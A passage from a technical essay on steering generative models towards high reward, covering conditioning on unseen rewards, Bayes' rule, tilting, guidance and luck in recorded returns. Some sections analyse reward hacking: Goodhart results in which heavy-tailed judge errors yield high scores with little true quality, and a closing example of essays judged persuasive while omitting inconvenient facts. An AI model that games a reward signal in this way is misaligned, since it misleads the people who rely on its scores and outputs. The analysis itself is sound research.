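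The theorem applies to any target, however high, because a bell curve gives every reward some probability, but the shortfall it allows grows with the target. If the shortfall for a target a is at most c × a² for some constant c, the model earns at least a − c × a². This lower bound peaks at a = 1/(2c). Asking for more than that lowers the guaranteed reward, even though the true reward on the subspace is a straight line.

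Yuan and colleagues saw a similar curve in a simulation. Their examples were 64-dimensional vectors on a 16-dimensional subspace. They trained the reward function on 8,192 examples and the diffusion model on 65,536, then averaged the results over five runs. The average reward rose almost in proportion to the target when targets were low, but began to fall at higher targets, where the rewards of individual examples also became more spread out. The distance from the subspace also grew, as did their measure of how much the requested distribution differed from the training data.

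The reward on the subspace was linear by design, so a perfect model would have come close to every request. The fall came from errors in the trained networks, so a correct assumption about the reward doesn't ensure that a trained network will follow it. For the turning reward, by contrast, the linear assumption is false. The subspace in one dimension is the whole line, so x = 6.4 lies on it and incurs no penalty for leaving it.

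The theorem also extends to smooth, curved reward functions, which would cover a smoothed version of the turn. However, the bound then contains factors that compare a model's possible error on the requested examples with its error on the training data. The assumptions don't keep these factors small for a target far from the data, so the problem of coverage returns when the reward is no longer assumed to be linear.

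### New combinations of familiar parts

Image generators routinely handle requests that nobody has made before, even though these results make extrapolation look fragile. Zack M. Davis raised this point in reply to Byrnes's argument that optimisation by conditioning fails in practice. Davis said optimists would answer that conditional sampling works very well, and he posted a picture that could not have been in the training data of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator.

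The picture of an astronaut on a horse shows that a model can respond sensibly to a request outside its training data, but that request was for unfamiliar content at a familiar level of quality. A request for an unseen reward is for a level of quality that no training example has. Davis's example is evidence about this kind of request only if an output better than any in the data would also be a new arrangement of things the model has already learned.

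Researchers who study new combinations of familiar values take care not to introduce new values at the same time. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) describes experiments with a grid of visual properties, in which a model trains on some combinations of values and must then produce the others. The training set always included every single value at least once, so that the tests measured the response to unseen combinations and not to unseen values. Training on more distinct combinations helped more than training on more images of each.

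What the request specifies also matters. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025), the researchers trained models on photographs of faces labelled by gender, hair colour and smile. The models saw four of the eight possible combinations of these labels. Success on the other four was associated with a loss defined on continuous values instead of discrete tokens, and with requests that gave complete information about each property. A single total reward is a very incomplete request, since it doesn't specify which properties should produce the total.

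Asking an image model for more objects than any training image contained is the closest visual analogue of asking for a reward above the maximum in the data. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, by Bradley (2025), examines when this works. The models that succeeded, unlike those that failed, computed the score locally, so that each region of the image depended only on nearby pixels and the relevant part of the request. When Bradley forced a failing model to work locally, it began to succeed, which is good evidence that locality was the cause. A local model can draw an extra object because the task within that object's region is the same as for any other object.

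*Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a way to get this effect without retraining. If a model was trained on images of one object at a given location, adding suitable versions of its scores for different locations can produce images of several objects. The extrapolation comes from the rule for combining the scores, which a person chose, so the model itself never has to generate anything outside its training data.

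This requires a reward that some combination of recorded values can earn. In the original log of the two-dial machine, neither dial passes 4, so a setting that earns more than 8 needs a dial value that isn't in the log, and recombining recorded values can't produce one.

Now suppose the log contains every setting in which at least one dial is at 4 or below. Each dial takes every value from 0 to 9, but the two are never high together, so the highest recorded reward is 9 + 4, or 13. The setting (9, 9) is a new combination of familiar values, and it earns the maximum of 18 only if the dials still add up when both are high. The log can't confirm this, since a machine that jams when both dials pass 4 would have produced the same records. Adding up is a more specific assumption than smoothness, but many machines, recipes and programs satisfy it at least roughly.

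A model that receives only the total must also handle a number, 18, that never occurs in the log, even though each dial contributes 9 in some entries. A developer could avoid this by recording each dial's contribution separately and asking for 9 from both. The request would then be a new combination of rewards the model has seen, much like a prompt that joins two familiar words. This works only where a developer can measure parts of the reward separately. It wouldn't help with the smaller log, where neither dial ever contributes more than 4.

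Recombining familiar parts helps only if the parts contribute in much the same way in each new arrangement. Button presses are too small for this. A winning run of Byrnes's video game consists of ordinary presses, but the effect of each press on the final score depends on everything around it. The letters in a new proof are too small for the same reason. A recorded way of dodging a missile might be a large enough part. But if no recorded run contains a way to damage the boss, recombining the runs is unlikely to supply one.

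Broad training gives a model more concepts to combine. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) presents a method for making an already trained model produce unseen combinations of concepts. The paper acknowledges that its tests assume the basic concepts are known. It argues that this setting is still useful for large models, because their training data is so broad that many apparently new requests are closer to new combinations than to new concepts. That is probably the best explanation of Davis's picture.

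Yuan and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by asking it for more reward instead of new content. They created the reward by attaching random output weights to an image-recognition network, and it happened to favour colourful natural scenes over dull ones. They then trained a second network to predict this reward from small labelled images, and used its predictions to steer the generator towards reward targets from 1 to 16.

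Higher targets raised the predicted reward, but they also widened the gap between the predicted and the true reward. The pictures became more colourful, and at the highest targets their quality declined. The generator's broad training did not prevent the problems caused by setting the target too high. In this experiment, though, some of the error came from the network that predicted the reward, which had trained only on small photographs and was applied here to images unlike them.

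## Can a separate reward model or guidance supply the missing answer?

A developer can avoid training q(x | r) directly by training one model that generates examples unconditionally and another that predicts an example's reward. Either Bayes' rule or exponential tilting can then combine the two models to give a definite answer for any request. Classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation, has a similar effect without an explicit reward model. All three methods avoid the case that the likelihood of q(x | r) leaves undefined, but their answers depend on assumptions about examples outside the data.

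### Reversing the question with Bayes' rule

By Bayes' rule, p(x | r) is proportional to p(x) × p(r | x). The generator supplies p(x), and the reward model supplies p(r | x), the probability of each reward for a given example. The reward of 8 is a possible output of the reward model, so neither network has to take an input it never trained on.

In the running example, a developer could fit a bell curve to the x values and a straight line with normal noise to the rewards. The probability of x at r = 8 is then proportional to

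exp(−x²/2) × exp(−2(8 − x)²),

which peaks where −x + 4(8 − x) = 0, at x = 6.4. This is Model A's answer. But the largest x among the 1,000 pairs is only about 3.2, so both factors at 6.4 come from the shapes the developer chose. Changing either shape outside the data changes the answer.

| Assumption | Centre of x at r = 8 |
|---|---|
| Bell curve for x, straight line for the reward | 6.4 |
| Only the recorded x values have any probability | 3.2 |
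| Beyond 3.2, log p(x) falls in a straight line instead of curving down | 7.2 |
| The true reward turns around at x = 4 | 4.0 |

The 1,000 pairs can hardly distinguish these cases. With no restriction on the form of p(x), maximum likelihood would even favor the second, because it puts all its probability on values that occurred. The answer is then the largest recorded x, since an x of 3.2 is about 380 times as likely to earn an 8 as an x of 2.9.

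The reversal does make better use of the data, as *Bayesian Reparameterization of Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Energy-based Models* (Ding, Che and colleagues, 2023) argues. The paper finds that ordinary return-conditioned networks tend to treat each return as a separate task, so they learn little about the few good episodes from the many mediocre ones. In its illustration, only three recorded samples have a return of 1, and none of them moves up, although the true probability of moving up given that return is one half. A network that relies on those three samples alone learns never to move up.

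The method trains one network to predict the action from the state and another to predict the return from the state and action, then multiplies the two probabilities. The return probabilities for an action must add up to 1, so an episode with a low return also lowers the estimated chance of a high return. Every episode therefore contributes to the answer for every return.

This doesn't extend to a return that never occurred. For games with a fixed set of moves, the method divides the range of returns into buckets. Training only lowers the probability of a bucket with no recorded returns, so the data don't determine which action the policy favours for that bucket.

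Ding and colleagues avoid the problem by never requesting rewards absent from the data. At each step, the software estimates the distribution of returns from the current state. It finds the highest threshold that the agent has at least probability δ of reaching and conditions on a return at or above it. With δ = 0.1 in the running example, the threshold would be about 1.4 and the average x about 1.6. Conditioning on an event of probability δ can increase any action's probability by a factor of at most 1/δ, which keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

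The method averaged 83.2 on nine simulated-robot datasets, compared with 74.7 for the Decision Transformer and 71.7 for RvS. Its scores on walker2d medium-replay, where RvS's performance collapsed at high targets, show what each part contributed.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 80.6 |
| Target fixed at the highest return in the dataset | 69.4 |
| Target reduced by each reward received, as in the Decision Transformer | 72.2 |
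| Adaptive target, but an ordinary return-conditioned network | 67.1 |

Both the Bayesian form and the choice of target mattered. The target started at a moderate value, because the robot starts from rest, and rose once the robot was moving well. Lowering δ raised the target and improved performance, but Ding and colleagues warn that setting δ too low leads to requests outside the data again. The improvement came from better answers to requests the data could support, so the experiment provides no evidence about a request like r = 8.

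### Tilting towards higher reward

Exponential tilting dispenses with the target reward. If r̂(x) is the reward model's prediction for x, the tilted distribution is

p_b(x) = p(x) × exp(b r̂(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 and b sets how strongly the distribution favours high predicted rewards. Of all distributions q, this one has the highest value of

(average of r̂(x) under q) − (1/b) × KL(q‖p).

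This is the usual objective for fine-tuning a generative model with reinforcement learning. The model earns predicted reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the original generator. To prove the identity, substitute the formula for p_b into the definition of the KL divergence:

KL(q‖p_b) = KL(q‖p) − b × (average of r̂(x) under q) + log Z.

Dividing by b and rearranging shows that the objective equals

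(1/b) × [log Z − KL(q‖p_b)].

Log Z doesn't depend on q, and the divergence is zero when q = p_b and positive otherwise, so the tilted distribution p_b is the unique best choice.

For the running example, the fitted reward model is r̂(x) = x. Tilting multiplies exp(−x²/2) by exp(bx), and completing the square gives exp(−(x − b)²/2) times a constant, so the tilt moves N(0, 1) to N(b, 1). A developer who sets b = 8 gets examples centred on 8, where the reward model predicts 8 because it is linear. If the true reward starts to fall at x = 4, the average true reward of those examples is 0. Setting b = 4 would have given an average of about 3.2.

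The KL penalty does not prevent this. At b = 8 the divergence is b²/2, or 32 nats, but the objective multiplies it by 1/8, so the penalty is only 4, half of the predicted reward of 8. A larger penalty would keep the examples nearer the middle of p(x), but KL divergence measures how unusual examples are for the generator, not whether anyone has scored examples like them.

Generators often train on far more examples than anyone has scored, as in the diffusion method of Yuan and colleagues. If the generator trained on a billion unscored x values, they would range up to about 6. Tilting with b = 5 would then produce examples within the range of the generator's training data, but the reward model has trained on nothing above 3.2.

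### Penalising untested predictions

Uehara, Zhao and colleagues proposed adding a second penalty alongside the KL penalty in *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024). Their method, BRAID, tilts by r̂(x) − ĝ(x), where ĝ(x) estimates how wrong the reward model could be at x. The new penalty discourages valid designs whose predicted reward is unreliable, while the KL penalty discourages invalid designs, such as a protein that can't fold.

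If the true reward never differs from r̂ by more than ĝ, then the penalised reward r̂ − ĝ is a lower bound on it, so an example with a high penalised reward must also have a high true reward. But the developer needs a way to obtain ĝ. One of the paper's two suggestions is to train several reward models on resampled versions of the data and use the lowest prediction. If the developer fits ten straight lines to resampled versions of the 1,000 pairs, the lowest prediction at x = 6.4 will be about 6.2, but the true value under the turning reward is 1.6. The ten lines agree because straight lines can't turn, so their agreement doesn't show that the reward keeps rising.

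Their other suggestion is a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predictions come with uncertainty estimates. With suitable settings, the uncertainty grows with distance from the data. Suppose ĝ is zero up to 3.2 and then grows by 1 for each unit of x. The penalised reward is then flat beyond 3.2, and tilting with b = 6.4 gives examples centred on 3.2 instead of 6.4. This is safe under the turning reward, but if the reward had kept rising, the examples would have received only half of the available reward.

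The main theorem bounds how far the fine-tuned model can fall short of any competing distribution of designs, after KL penalties. The bound is 2√C times the typical size of ĝ on the scored data, where C is the largest ratio of the competitor's density to the density of the scored data. If the competitor produces designs outside that data, C is infinite. Uehara and colleagues therefore give a second version for reward models that are linear in some set of features, where C compares only the sizes of those features. In the running example, with a straight line through the origin, C is the average x² under the competitor divided by the average x² in the data. For a competitor centred on 8, C is 65, which is large but finite. However, this version assumes that the true reward is linear in the chosen features, and the turning reward is not.

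Their experiments come close to testing an unseen reward because they removed the best examples from the data. They started with about 700,000 DNA sequences and 300,000 RNA sequences with measured activity, and set some aside to train a network that stood in for the true reward. From the rest, they discarded the top 5% of DNA sequences and the top 40% of RNA sequences. BRAID then produced sequences with higher rewards than fine-tuning on r̂ alone, and both did better than diffusion models conditioned on the top 5% of the remaining data.

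The comparison shows that a reward model can extrapolate usefully in biology and that caution helps. It doesn't show how a conditional model responds to an unseen reward, because the conditional models were asked for the top class in their own data. The evaluation reward was also a network's prediction, not a laboratory measurement, and Uehara and colleagues used a limited number of queries to that network to choose settings such as penalty strength.

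### Guidance with a number

Classifier-free guidance makes an image generator follow its prompt more closely. A diffusion model learns to generate examples both with a condition o and without one. At each denoising step, the software computes the score (the direction in which probability rises fastest) both ways and adds w times the difference to the unconditional score. Ideally, the resulting distribution is proportional to

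p(x) × [p(x | o) / p(x)]ʷ.

With w = 0 the model ignores the condition, with w = 1 it samples from p(x | o) as usual, and a larger w exaggerates whatever distinguishes examples with the condition from examples in general. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is proportional to p(o | x), so guidance uses an implicit reward model. (A real sampler only approximates this formula, because it combines the scores at every noise level, not just at the end.)

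In the running example, a user might ask for r = 3, which is near the top of the data, and increase w, hoping to get more than 3. The distribution is then proportional to exp(−x²/2) × exp(−2w(3 − x)²), which has a mean of 12w/(1 + 4w). The mean is 2.4 at w = 1 and 2.67 at w = 2, and it never exceeds 3. Guidance makes the model match the requested label more exactly, so when the label is 3, an example whose reward should be 5 is as poor a match as one whose reward should be 1.

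*Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (Zhou and Levine, 2026) derives the same result for policies that take a numerical advantage as input. It also reports that this input often barely affects the actions these policies choose. On 20 simulated tasks, raising the requested advantage from the 10th to the 90th percentile changed the chosen actions less than half as much as changing the random noise did. Guidance can't help much in that case, because the two scores it subtracts are nearly the same.

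### Guidance with a label for "good"

Guidance keeps pushing upwards if better examples are always more likely to have the label. In the running example, "recorded reward above 2" is such a label, and about 37 of the 1,000 pairs have it. The table shows where guidance leads with the exact probabilities and with a developer's approximation of the 37 examples by a bell curve with the same mean and spread.

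| Guidance weight w | Most probable x, exact | Most probable x, bell-curve fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.89 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 2.37 | 2.45 |
| 10 | 2.75 | 2.69 |
| 100 | 3.27 | 2.80 |
| 10,000 | 3.95 | 2.80 |

The exact version has no upper limit, but it progresses slowly because nearly every example with x above 3 already has the label, so the label hardly distinguishes a 4 from a 5. The bell-curve fit stops at 2.80. A bell curve describes 37 examples reasonably well, but its tail determines whether more guidance has any effect. If the reward starts to fall at 4, a correct label probability would start to fall there too, but a model trained on the 1,000 pairs wouldn't reflect that.

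*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) proves that this kind of guidance improves a policy. Suppose the new policy multiplies the old one's action probabilities by f(A)ʷ, where A is the action's advantage and f is bounded, nonnegative and nondecreasing. The new policy's expected return is then at least as high as the old one's, and raising w never lowers it. The proof relies on f giving more weight to actions with higher values, which means that reweighting can't lower the average value. If f is the exponential function, the result is exponential tilting, with w in the role of b.

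The theorem assumes exact advantages and exact scores for every action the guided policy might take. Frans and colleagues note that a policy may perform worse in practice if guidance takes it too far from the recorded behaviour. A practical advantage of guidance over tilting during training is that the developer can try many values of w on one trained network.

For offline reinforcement learning, Frans and colleagues labeled an action "good" if its estimated advantage was at least zero. The label is certain for some actions and impossible for others, so f is always 1 or 0, and raising either to a positive power changes nothing. According to the theorem, every positive w should therefore produce the same policy. In the experiments, however, performance rose with w, and the best weights on the ExORL benchmark ranged from 3 to 30. This is presumably because the network (or the approximate sampler)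 blurs the boundary between good and bad actions and extrapolates past it. If so, the gain is another product of inductive bias. They also found that one network shared between the labels extrapolated better than separate networks, which fits this explanation.

Experiments compared guidance with advantage-weighted regression, which imitates the recorded actions but gives each one a weight that rises exponentially with its advantage. Both methods used the same value estimates. Guidance did better on eight of nine ExORL tasks, but on nine OGBench tasks it did better on four, worse on four and equally well on one.

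The theorem is more informative about the second set of experiments, where the condition is a goal for the robot to reach. Some actions are more likely than others to lead to the goal, so the implied f takes many values and raising w should help. The table compares success rates for ordinary conditioning and for guidance with w = 3.

| Task | w = 1 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Point robot, giant maze | 4% | 30% |
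| Moving a cube, using camera images | 13% | 37% |
| Humanoid robot, medium maze, with subgoals | 23% | 64% |
| Point robot, large maze, with subgoals | 75% | 57% |

Guidance made the robot better at reaching its goals on most tasks, though on some, performance declined once w passed a certain point. The goals were places in the maze or positions of objects, and none of them was an unseen value.

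### Guidance with two numbers

Zhou and Levine avoid the ceiling on numerical labels by using two labels. They subtract the score for a low label from the score for a high one and add w times the difference to the unconditional score. If the labels are measurements of advantage with normally distributed noise, the squared terms cancel, and the result is exactly an exponential tilt.

In the running example, the model's distributions for the labels 3 and 1 are bell curves with means of 2.4 and 0.8 and a variance of 0.2, so their scores differ by (2.4 − 0.8)/0.2, or 8, at every x. Adding 8w to the unconditional score of −x gives the score of N(8w, 1). With w = 1, the generated examples centre on 8, even though the user asked only for rewards of 1 and 3, and the data contain many examples near both.

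The examples from which the model learned about r = 3 mostly lie between x = 1.5 and x = 3.3. Sampling around x = 8 relies on the difference between the two scores staying constant far beyond that range. It does for two bell curves with equal spread, but a flexible network could fit the same pairs and have a different score difference at x = 8. Sampling can therefore produce examples far outside the data even when it uses only labels found in the data.

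Zhou and Levine train the policy on extra actions to make it respond more strongly to its label. They sample these actions from the unconditional policy and label them with their estimated advantages, which gives the network more varied labels in each state. They report better results than earlier methods on 26 long tasks with sparse rewards. But the extra labels come from the learned value estimate, so its errors enter the training data.

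### When the reward formula is known

In *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models*, Peysakhovich and Berman (2026) extended guidance to models that generate one token at a time and to rewards that a user chooses after training. They trained a small language model to write a molecule's chemical formula from a list of its properties, such as weight and solubility in fat. The reward is a known function of those properties, so the reward model also covers cases outside the data.

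The method samples property lists from real molecules, rather than working out which properties would maximise the reward and asking for them. For each list, it computes how conditioning on that list changes the log-probability of every possible next token. It then averages these changes, with positive weights for lists that earn an above-average reward and negative weights for the rest, and adds the result to the unconditional log-probabilities.

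Bayes' rule explains why this should work. The expected final reward after a given token is exactly a weighted average, over all property lists, of the ratio between the token's conditional and unconditional probabilities. The method approximates a tilt by that expected reward, because it averages the logarithms of the ratios instead of the ratios and draws the lists from the whole dataset, not from the molecules still reachable from the current beginning. It also permits only tokens in the top 95% of the unconditional probability, partly because the ratios become unreliable when a token's unconditional probability is tiny.

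They tested 24 reward functions. Scores are on a scale where the unguided model gets 0 and a molecule with the ideal properties gets 1. The last column shows results for a function that rewards drug-likeness and penalises solubility in fat.

| Method | Mean of 24 functions | Drug-like but not fat-soluble |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the ideal properties | 0.73 | −0.14 |
| Guidance with 64 property lists | 0.56 | 0.59 |
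| Reinforcement learning, 2,000 steps | 0.76 | 0.59 |

Asking for the ideal properties beat guidance on average, but in the last column it did worse than making no request. Peysakhovich and Berman report that it did worse than guidance on four functions where the ideal combined a high value of one property with a low value of another, although the two usually rise together. Such combinations are rare in the training data. Guidance did better because its individual requests all described molecules that exist.

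Restricting guidance to familiar tokens and property lists can also lower the reward it achieves. On a function that rewards heavy, drug-like molecules without limit, reinforcement learning reached 2.84 and guidance only 0.59. Peysakhovich and Berman say that on several such functions, reinforcement learning produced valid molecules very unlike any in the training set, and that they can't tell whether this is legitimate optimisation or exploitation of the formula. Because the reward is known exactly, the remaining uncertainty is about the tails of p(x), that is, which unfamiliar molecules the generator can still produce competently.

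### What changes when the gap moves

All these methods move the gap from q(x | r) to the reward model, explicit or implied, and to the tails of p(x), which makes it easier to close with new measurements. Suppose a developer generates x = 6.4 and measures a reward of 1.6, because the reward peaks at 4. For a reward-conditioned model, the new pair adds a term to the loss at r = 1.6 but none at r = 8, so the model could still return 6.4 for r = 8. For a reward model, the same pair corrects the prediction at x = 6.4, and Bayes' rule or tilting will then give other values of x more probability. One measurement is enough to expose the error here because the two predictions for x = 6.4 differ by almost ten standard deviations of the noise.

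Guidance can also use new scores if the developer retrains its label each time they arrive. *PrefPI* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this with robot policies. In each round, a user picked the best of the robot's latest attempts, and guidance steered the next policy towards them. The paper proves that, in an idealised version of one round, a larger guidance weight w never lowers the average quality by the user's standard.

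In their test on a real robot arm, the user preferred attempts that lifted an object higher. After three rounds of 50 attempts, the maximum height rose from 10.7 cm to 19.8 cm. In simulation, the robot's new paths lay largely outside the region the original policy had visited. The most aggressive steering there also reduced the task completion rate by 20–30%, because the label rewarded the preferred style of movement and the policy had moved away from the behaviour that made it reliable.

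## Does a higher recorded reward mean a higher true reward?

Even if a developer had the exact distribution of x given r, a request for 8 in the running example would produce examples with an average true reward of 6.4. The other 1.6 came from the judge's errors, which raised the recorded scores. If the same judge scored the new examples, those scores would also average 6.4, because a model can reproduce the x of a high-scoring pair but not the error in its score.

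A shortfall of one fifth is fairly harmless. The average true reward rises by 0.8 for each extra point requested, so a user can still increase it by requesting more. In other settings, even the exact answer gets worse as the requested reward rises.

### High returns that come from luck

*Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a choice between two actions. The first gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.01 and nothing otherwise, and the second always gives 10. A user who asks for 100 always gets the first action, because the second never gives 100, but the first action's average reward is only 1. A request for 10 would have produced the second action and a reward of 10. The conditional distribution is correct for both requests, but it describes which action came before each reward, and the user wants to know which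 action has the highest average reward.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, constructed a similar problem with three actions, each of which appears in a third of the episodes. The safe action always pays 1. One gamble pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5 because its losses are large, and the other gamble averages −5. Of the episodes that earned exactly 1, two-thirds used the safe action and a third used the first gamble. A model that has learned this perfectly will gamble a third of the time when asked for 1, and will earn

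(2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5) = −0.17

on average. More data can't help, since this is already the answer for unlimited data. In their experiment, the Decision Transformer's best average was −0.02, although the safe action guarantees 1.

The problem arises because keeping only the episodes that earned 1 removes every episode in which the gamble lost, so the gamble looks like a certain win in those that remain. Paster and colleagues prove more generally that, for policies that remember the whole episode, a target that occurs in the data is reliably achievable if and only if conditioning on it leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged. In the example, conditioning on a return of 1 changes the gamble's chance of winning from one half to one. The coverage theorem avoids such cases by requiring a nearly deterministic environment, a condition that Rawat lists among the method's fundamental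 limitations.

Russo proves that exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate. This is consistent with the failures above because the theorem covers only the chance of the chosen event, which need not be what the user cares about. Suppose the log in the example from Wang and colleagues contains each action half the time, and "success" means earning 100. Conditioning on success doubles the success rate, from 0.5% to 1%, but lowers the average return from 5.5 to 1. Russo warns that defining success as a return above some threshold can produce a larger improvement on that measure while making the real objective worse.

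Russo also notes that imitating a lucky run copies its actions but cannot recreate its luck. When a language model writes text, the tokens it chooses fully determine the result, because each one is added to the end. Luck can still affect the score that someone gives the finished text.

### Replacing the label with an average

Paster and colleagues proposed a method called ESPER, which keeps reward conditioning but changes the label. It has three steps:

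1. A network sorts the recorded episodes into clusters. Its loss rewards clusters that help predict the agent's actions and penalises clusters that help predict what the environment does next.
2. A second network estimates the average return of each cluster.
3. A return-conditioned policy trains on the recorded actions, with these averages in place of the individual returns.

In the gambling problem, a good clustering puts each action in its own cluster, with average rewards of −5, −2.5 and 1. The winning gambles no longer have the label 1, so a request for a reward of 1 produces only the safe action.

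The new labels also change which requests are absent from the data. In the two-action example, the labels would become 1 and 10, so a target of 100 would no longer occur. These labels describe the problem more accurately, since no policy averages more than 10. But the training loss would no longer constrain the response to a target of 100, and a user who had read the original log might still ask for it.

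Paster and colleagues also tested ESPER on two games. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it sometimes fails to block in the rightmost column. Half the data comes from a nearly perfect player and half from one that always plays in that column, relying on that mistake. In a shortened version of the puzzle game 2048, new tiles appear at random and the player wins by making a 128 tile. The table gives the best average return after tuning the target, and the maximum is 1 on every task. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is a standard method that estimates the value of each action.

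| Task | Conditioning on the return | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper gives inconsistent results for return conditioning in Connect Four. Its text reports a maximum of 0.2, which corresponds to winning about 60% of games, while its main table reports 0.8. A simpler network without a transformer scored 0.24. ESPER did better than return conditioning whether the figure in the text or the one in the table is correct.

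In the game 2048, the return-conditioned model did no better with all 5 million recorded steps than with 5% of them, whereas ESPER came closer to its targets as the data grew. This would be expected if the return-conditioned model had already learned the exact conditional distribution and the error came from that distribution itself. On the gambling task, versions of ESPER whose clusters revealed more about the environment's random outcomes earned less, which supports the theorem.

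ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment to remove luck from its clusters. Its first step is also sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and different clusterings of the same log can produce different policies. Deterministic environments have no luck to remove, and ESPER performed about as well as the Decision Transformer on simulated robots.

### Checking actions against their average return

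Wang and colleagues kept the original returns as labels and added a critic, a network that predicts the average and spread of the returns that follow an action. While training the policy, they penalised the gap between the requested return and the critic's predicted average for the action the policy chooses. With suitable settings, the penalty is larger when the average is below the request than when it is above. In the two-action example, the critic predicts an average return of 1 for the gamble, so a lucky win no longer makes the gamble look like the right choice for a request of 100.

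Wang and colleagues tested this on a problem with two slot machines, where the recorded player usually chose the worse one. In one version, the better machine pays out 90% of the time and the other 10%, but the player chose the better one only 10% of the time. Each machine therefore accounts for half of the recorded wins. An exact return-conditioned policy asked for a win would choose each machine half the time and win 50% of its games. In their tests, the Decision Transformer settled on poor choices, while their own method came close to the best possible result.

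The critic raised the Decision Transformer's average score on nine simulated-robot datasets from 77.7 to 82.4. About 70% of the gain came from one dataset, for a one-legged hopping robot. These environments are almost deterministic, so the gain probably comes more from using mediocre episodes better than from correcting for luck.

The critic term uses only returns from the log, so it doesn't constrain what the policy does when asked for a return higher than any recorded. Wang and colleagues tested whether the robot earned the return they asked for, but only with targets from zero up to the usual one. They kept the ordinary imitation loss, which holds the policy close to the recorded actions, because the critic tends to overestimate actions that aren't in the log.

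Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, study an update that needs no target. It multiplies the probability of each action by the action's expected return, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the two actions start at 50% each, the probability of the one that always pays 10 rises to 10/11, and the average return rises from 5.5 to about 9.2. A rare payment of 100 affects the update only in proportion to how often it happens.

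### Errors in the score

An error in the score has a similar effect, because the model can't reproduce it either. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the recorded reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. They then ask what happens to the average of V among examples with U above a threshold t, as t grows without limit. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.)

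The answer depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. One theorem describes when selection on the recorded reward fails completely. It assumes that:

- The true reward and the error are independent, and the true reward has a finite average.
- The error is subexponential, which means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, almost always just one of them is large.
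- Large true rewards are much rarer than large errors. For some p above 1, the chance that V exceeds t, multiplied by tᵖ and divided by the chance that X exceeds t, goes to zero.

The average true reward of the selected examples then approaches the average over all examples, so selecting for an extremely high score is no better than choosing at random.

A second theorem gives conditions under which the average true reward of the selected examples grows without limit. The error must again be independent of the true reward, and its tail must be so light that the chance of the error exceeding t + 1, divided by the chance of it exceeding t, goes to zero as t grows. The true reward must have a finite average and no upper limit.

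Both theorems cover selection by a threshold, while a reward-conditioned model is given an exact target. In the running example, selecting on an exact value gives similar results. The table compares the original normal error with an error drawn from a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but has much heavier tails. Both errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the true reward is still drawn from N(0, 1).

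| Target reward | Average true reward, normal error | Average true reward, Student-t error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 6.4 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 16 | 0.2 |

When the target is 20 and the error is normally distributed, a very large error is extremely unlikely, so the most probable explanation is a true reward of 16 and an error of 4. With the Student-t error, about one example in 300,000 has an error above 20, whereas a true reward above 16 occurs less than once in 10⁵⁷ examples, so nearly every example with a recorded reward of 20 has an ordinary true reward and a very large error.

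The two columns barely differ at a target of 2, where data are plentiful. With Student-t errors, the average true reward peaks at about 2.3 when the target is a little above 3, then declines. A model that extrapolated the rising trend from lower targets would produce an x between 6 and 7 when asked for 8. Its conditional distribution would be wrong, but it would get a far higher true reward than the exact distribution would, because the true reward here keeps rising with x.

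Kwa and colleagues also prove that the KL penalty used in ordinary fine-tuning can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. A policy can stay very close to the original model and still get a very high recorded reward by occasionally producing outputs with enormous errors.

### How bad are the errors in practice?

Kwa and colleagues checked whether the scores from two openly available reward models have heavy tails. One was Starling 7B, whose scores for 16,000 pieces of text written by a language model roughly followed a bell curve. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to interpret, with one outlier. A targeted search for high-scoring text found nothing extreme enough to cause the catastrophic case.

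This is reassuring about two fairly small models, but light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors. The researchers also could search only a tiny fraction of the possible texts.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption, because a real judge's errors probably depend on what is being judged. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an online discussion of the theorems, explains that other work had already shown that pursuing one goal can harm another, and the theorems assume independence to show that things can go wrong even without such a conflict. That justifies the assumption in the theorem about failure, but it doesn't make the theorem about success apply to a real judge.

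Kwa and colleagues give an example with light-tailed errors that average zero at every level of true reward. The true reward follows N(0, 1). Examples with a true reward between −1 and 1 get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others get an exact score. Very high scores come almost entirely from the middle group, because an error of 10 there is far more common than a true reward of 10. As the score threshold for selection rises, the average true reward of the selected examples approaches at most 1.

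Earlier experiments had found that optimising a learned reward too strongly lowers the true reward. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that the error and the true reward are not independent, since the reward models they tested appeared to have light tails. A text may earn an unusually large error because of features that make it worse.

### Being good and appearing good

Suppose the judge in the running example scores how good each example appears, and this score keeps rising with x, while the true reward is the one that starts to fall after x = 4. For example, an essay might become more persuasive because its writer has started to leave out inconvenient facts, and the judge doesn't notice.

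The judge's labels could measure either true quality or apparent quality. The 1,000 pairs probably contain no x above 4. If so, both accounts fit every pair equally well and differ only on examples nobody has scored.

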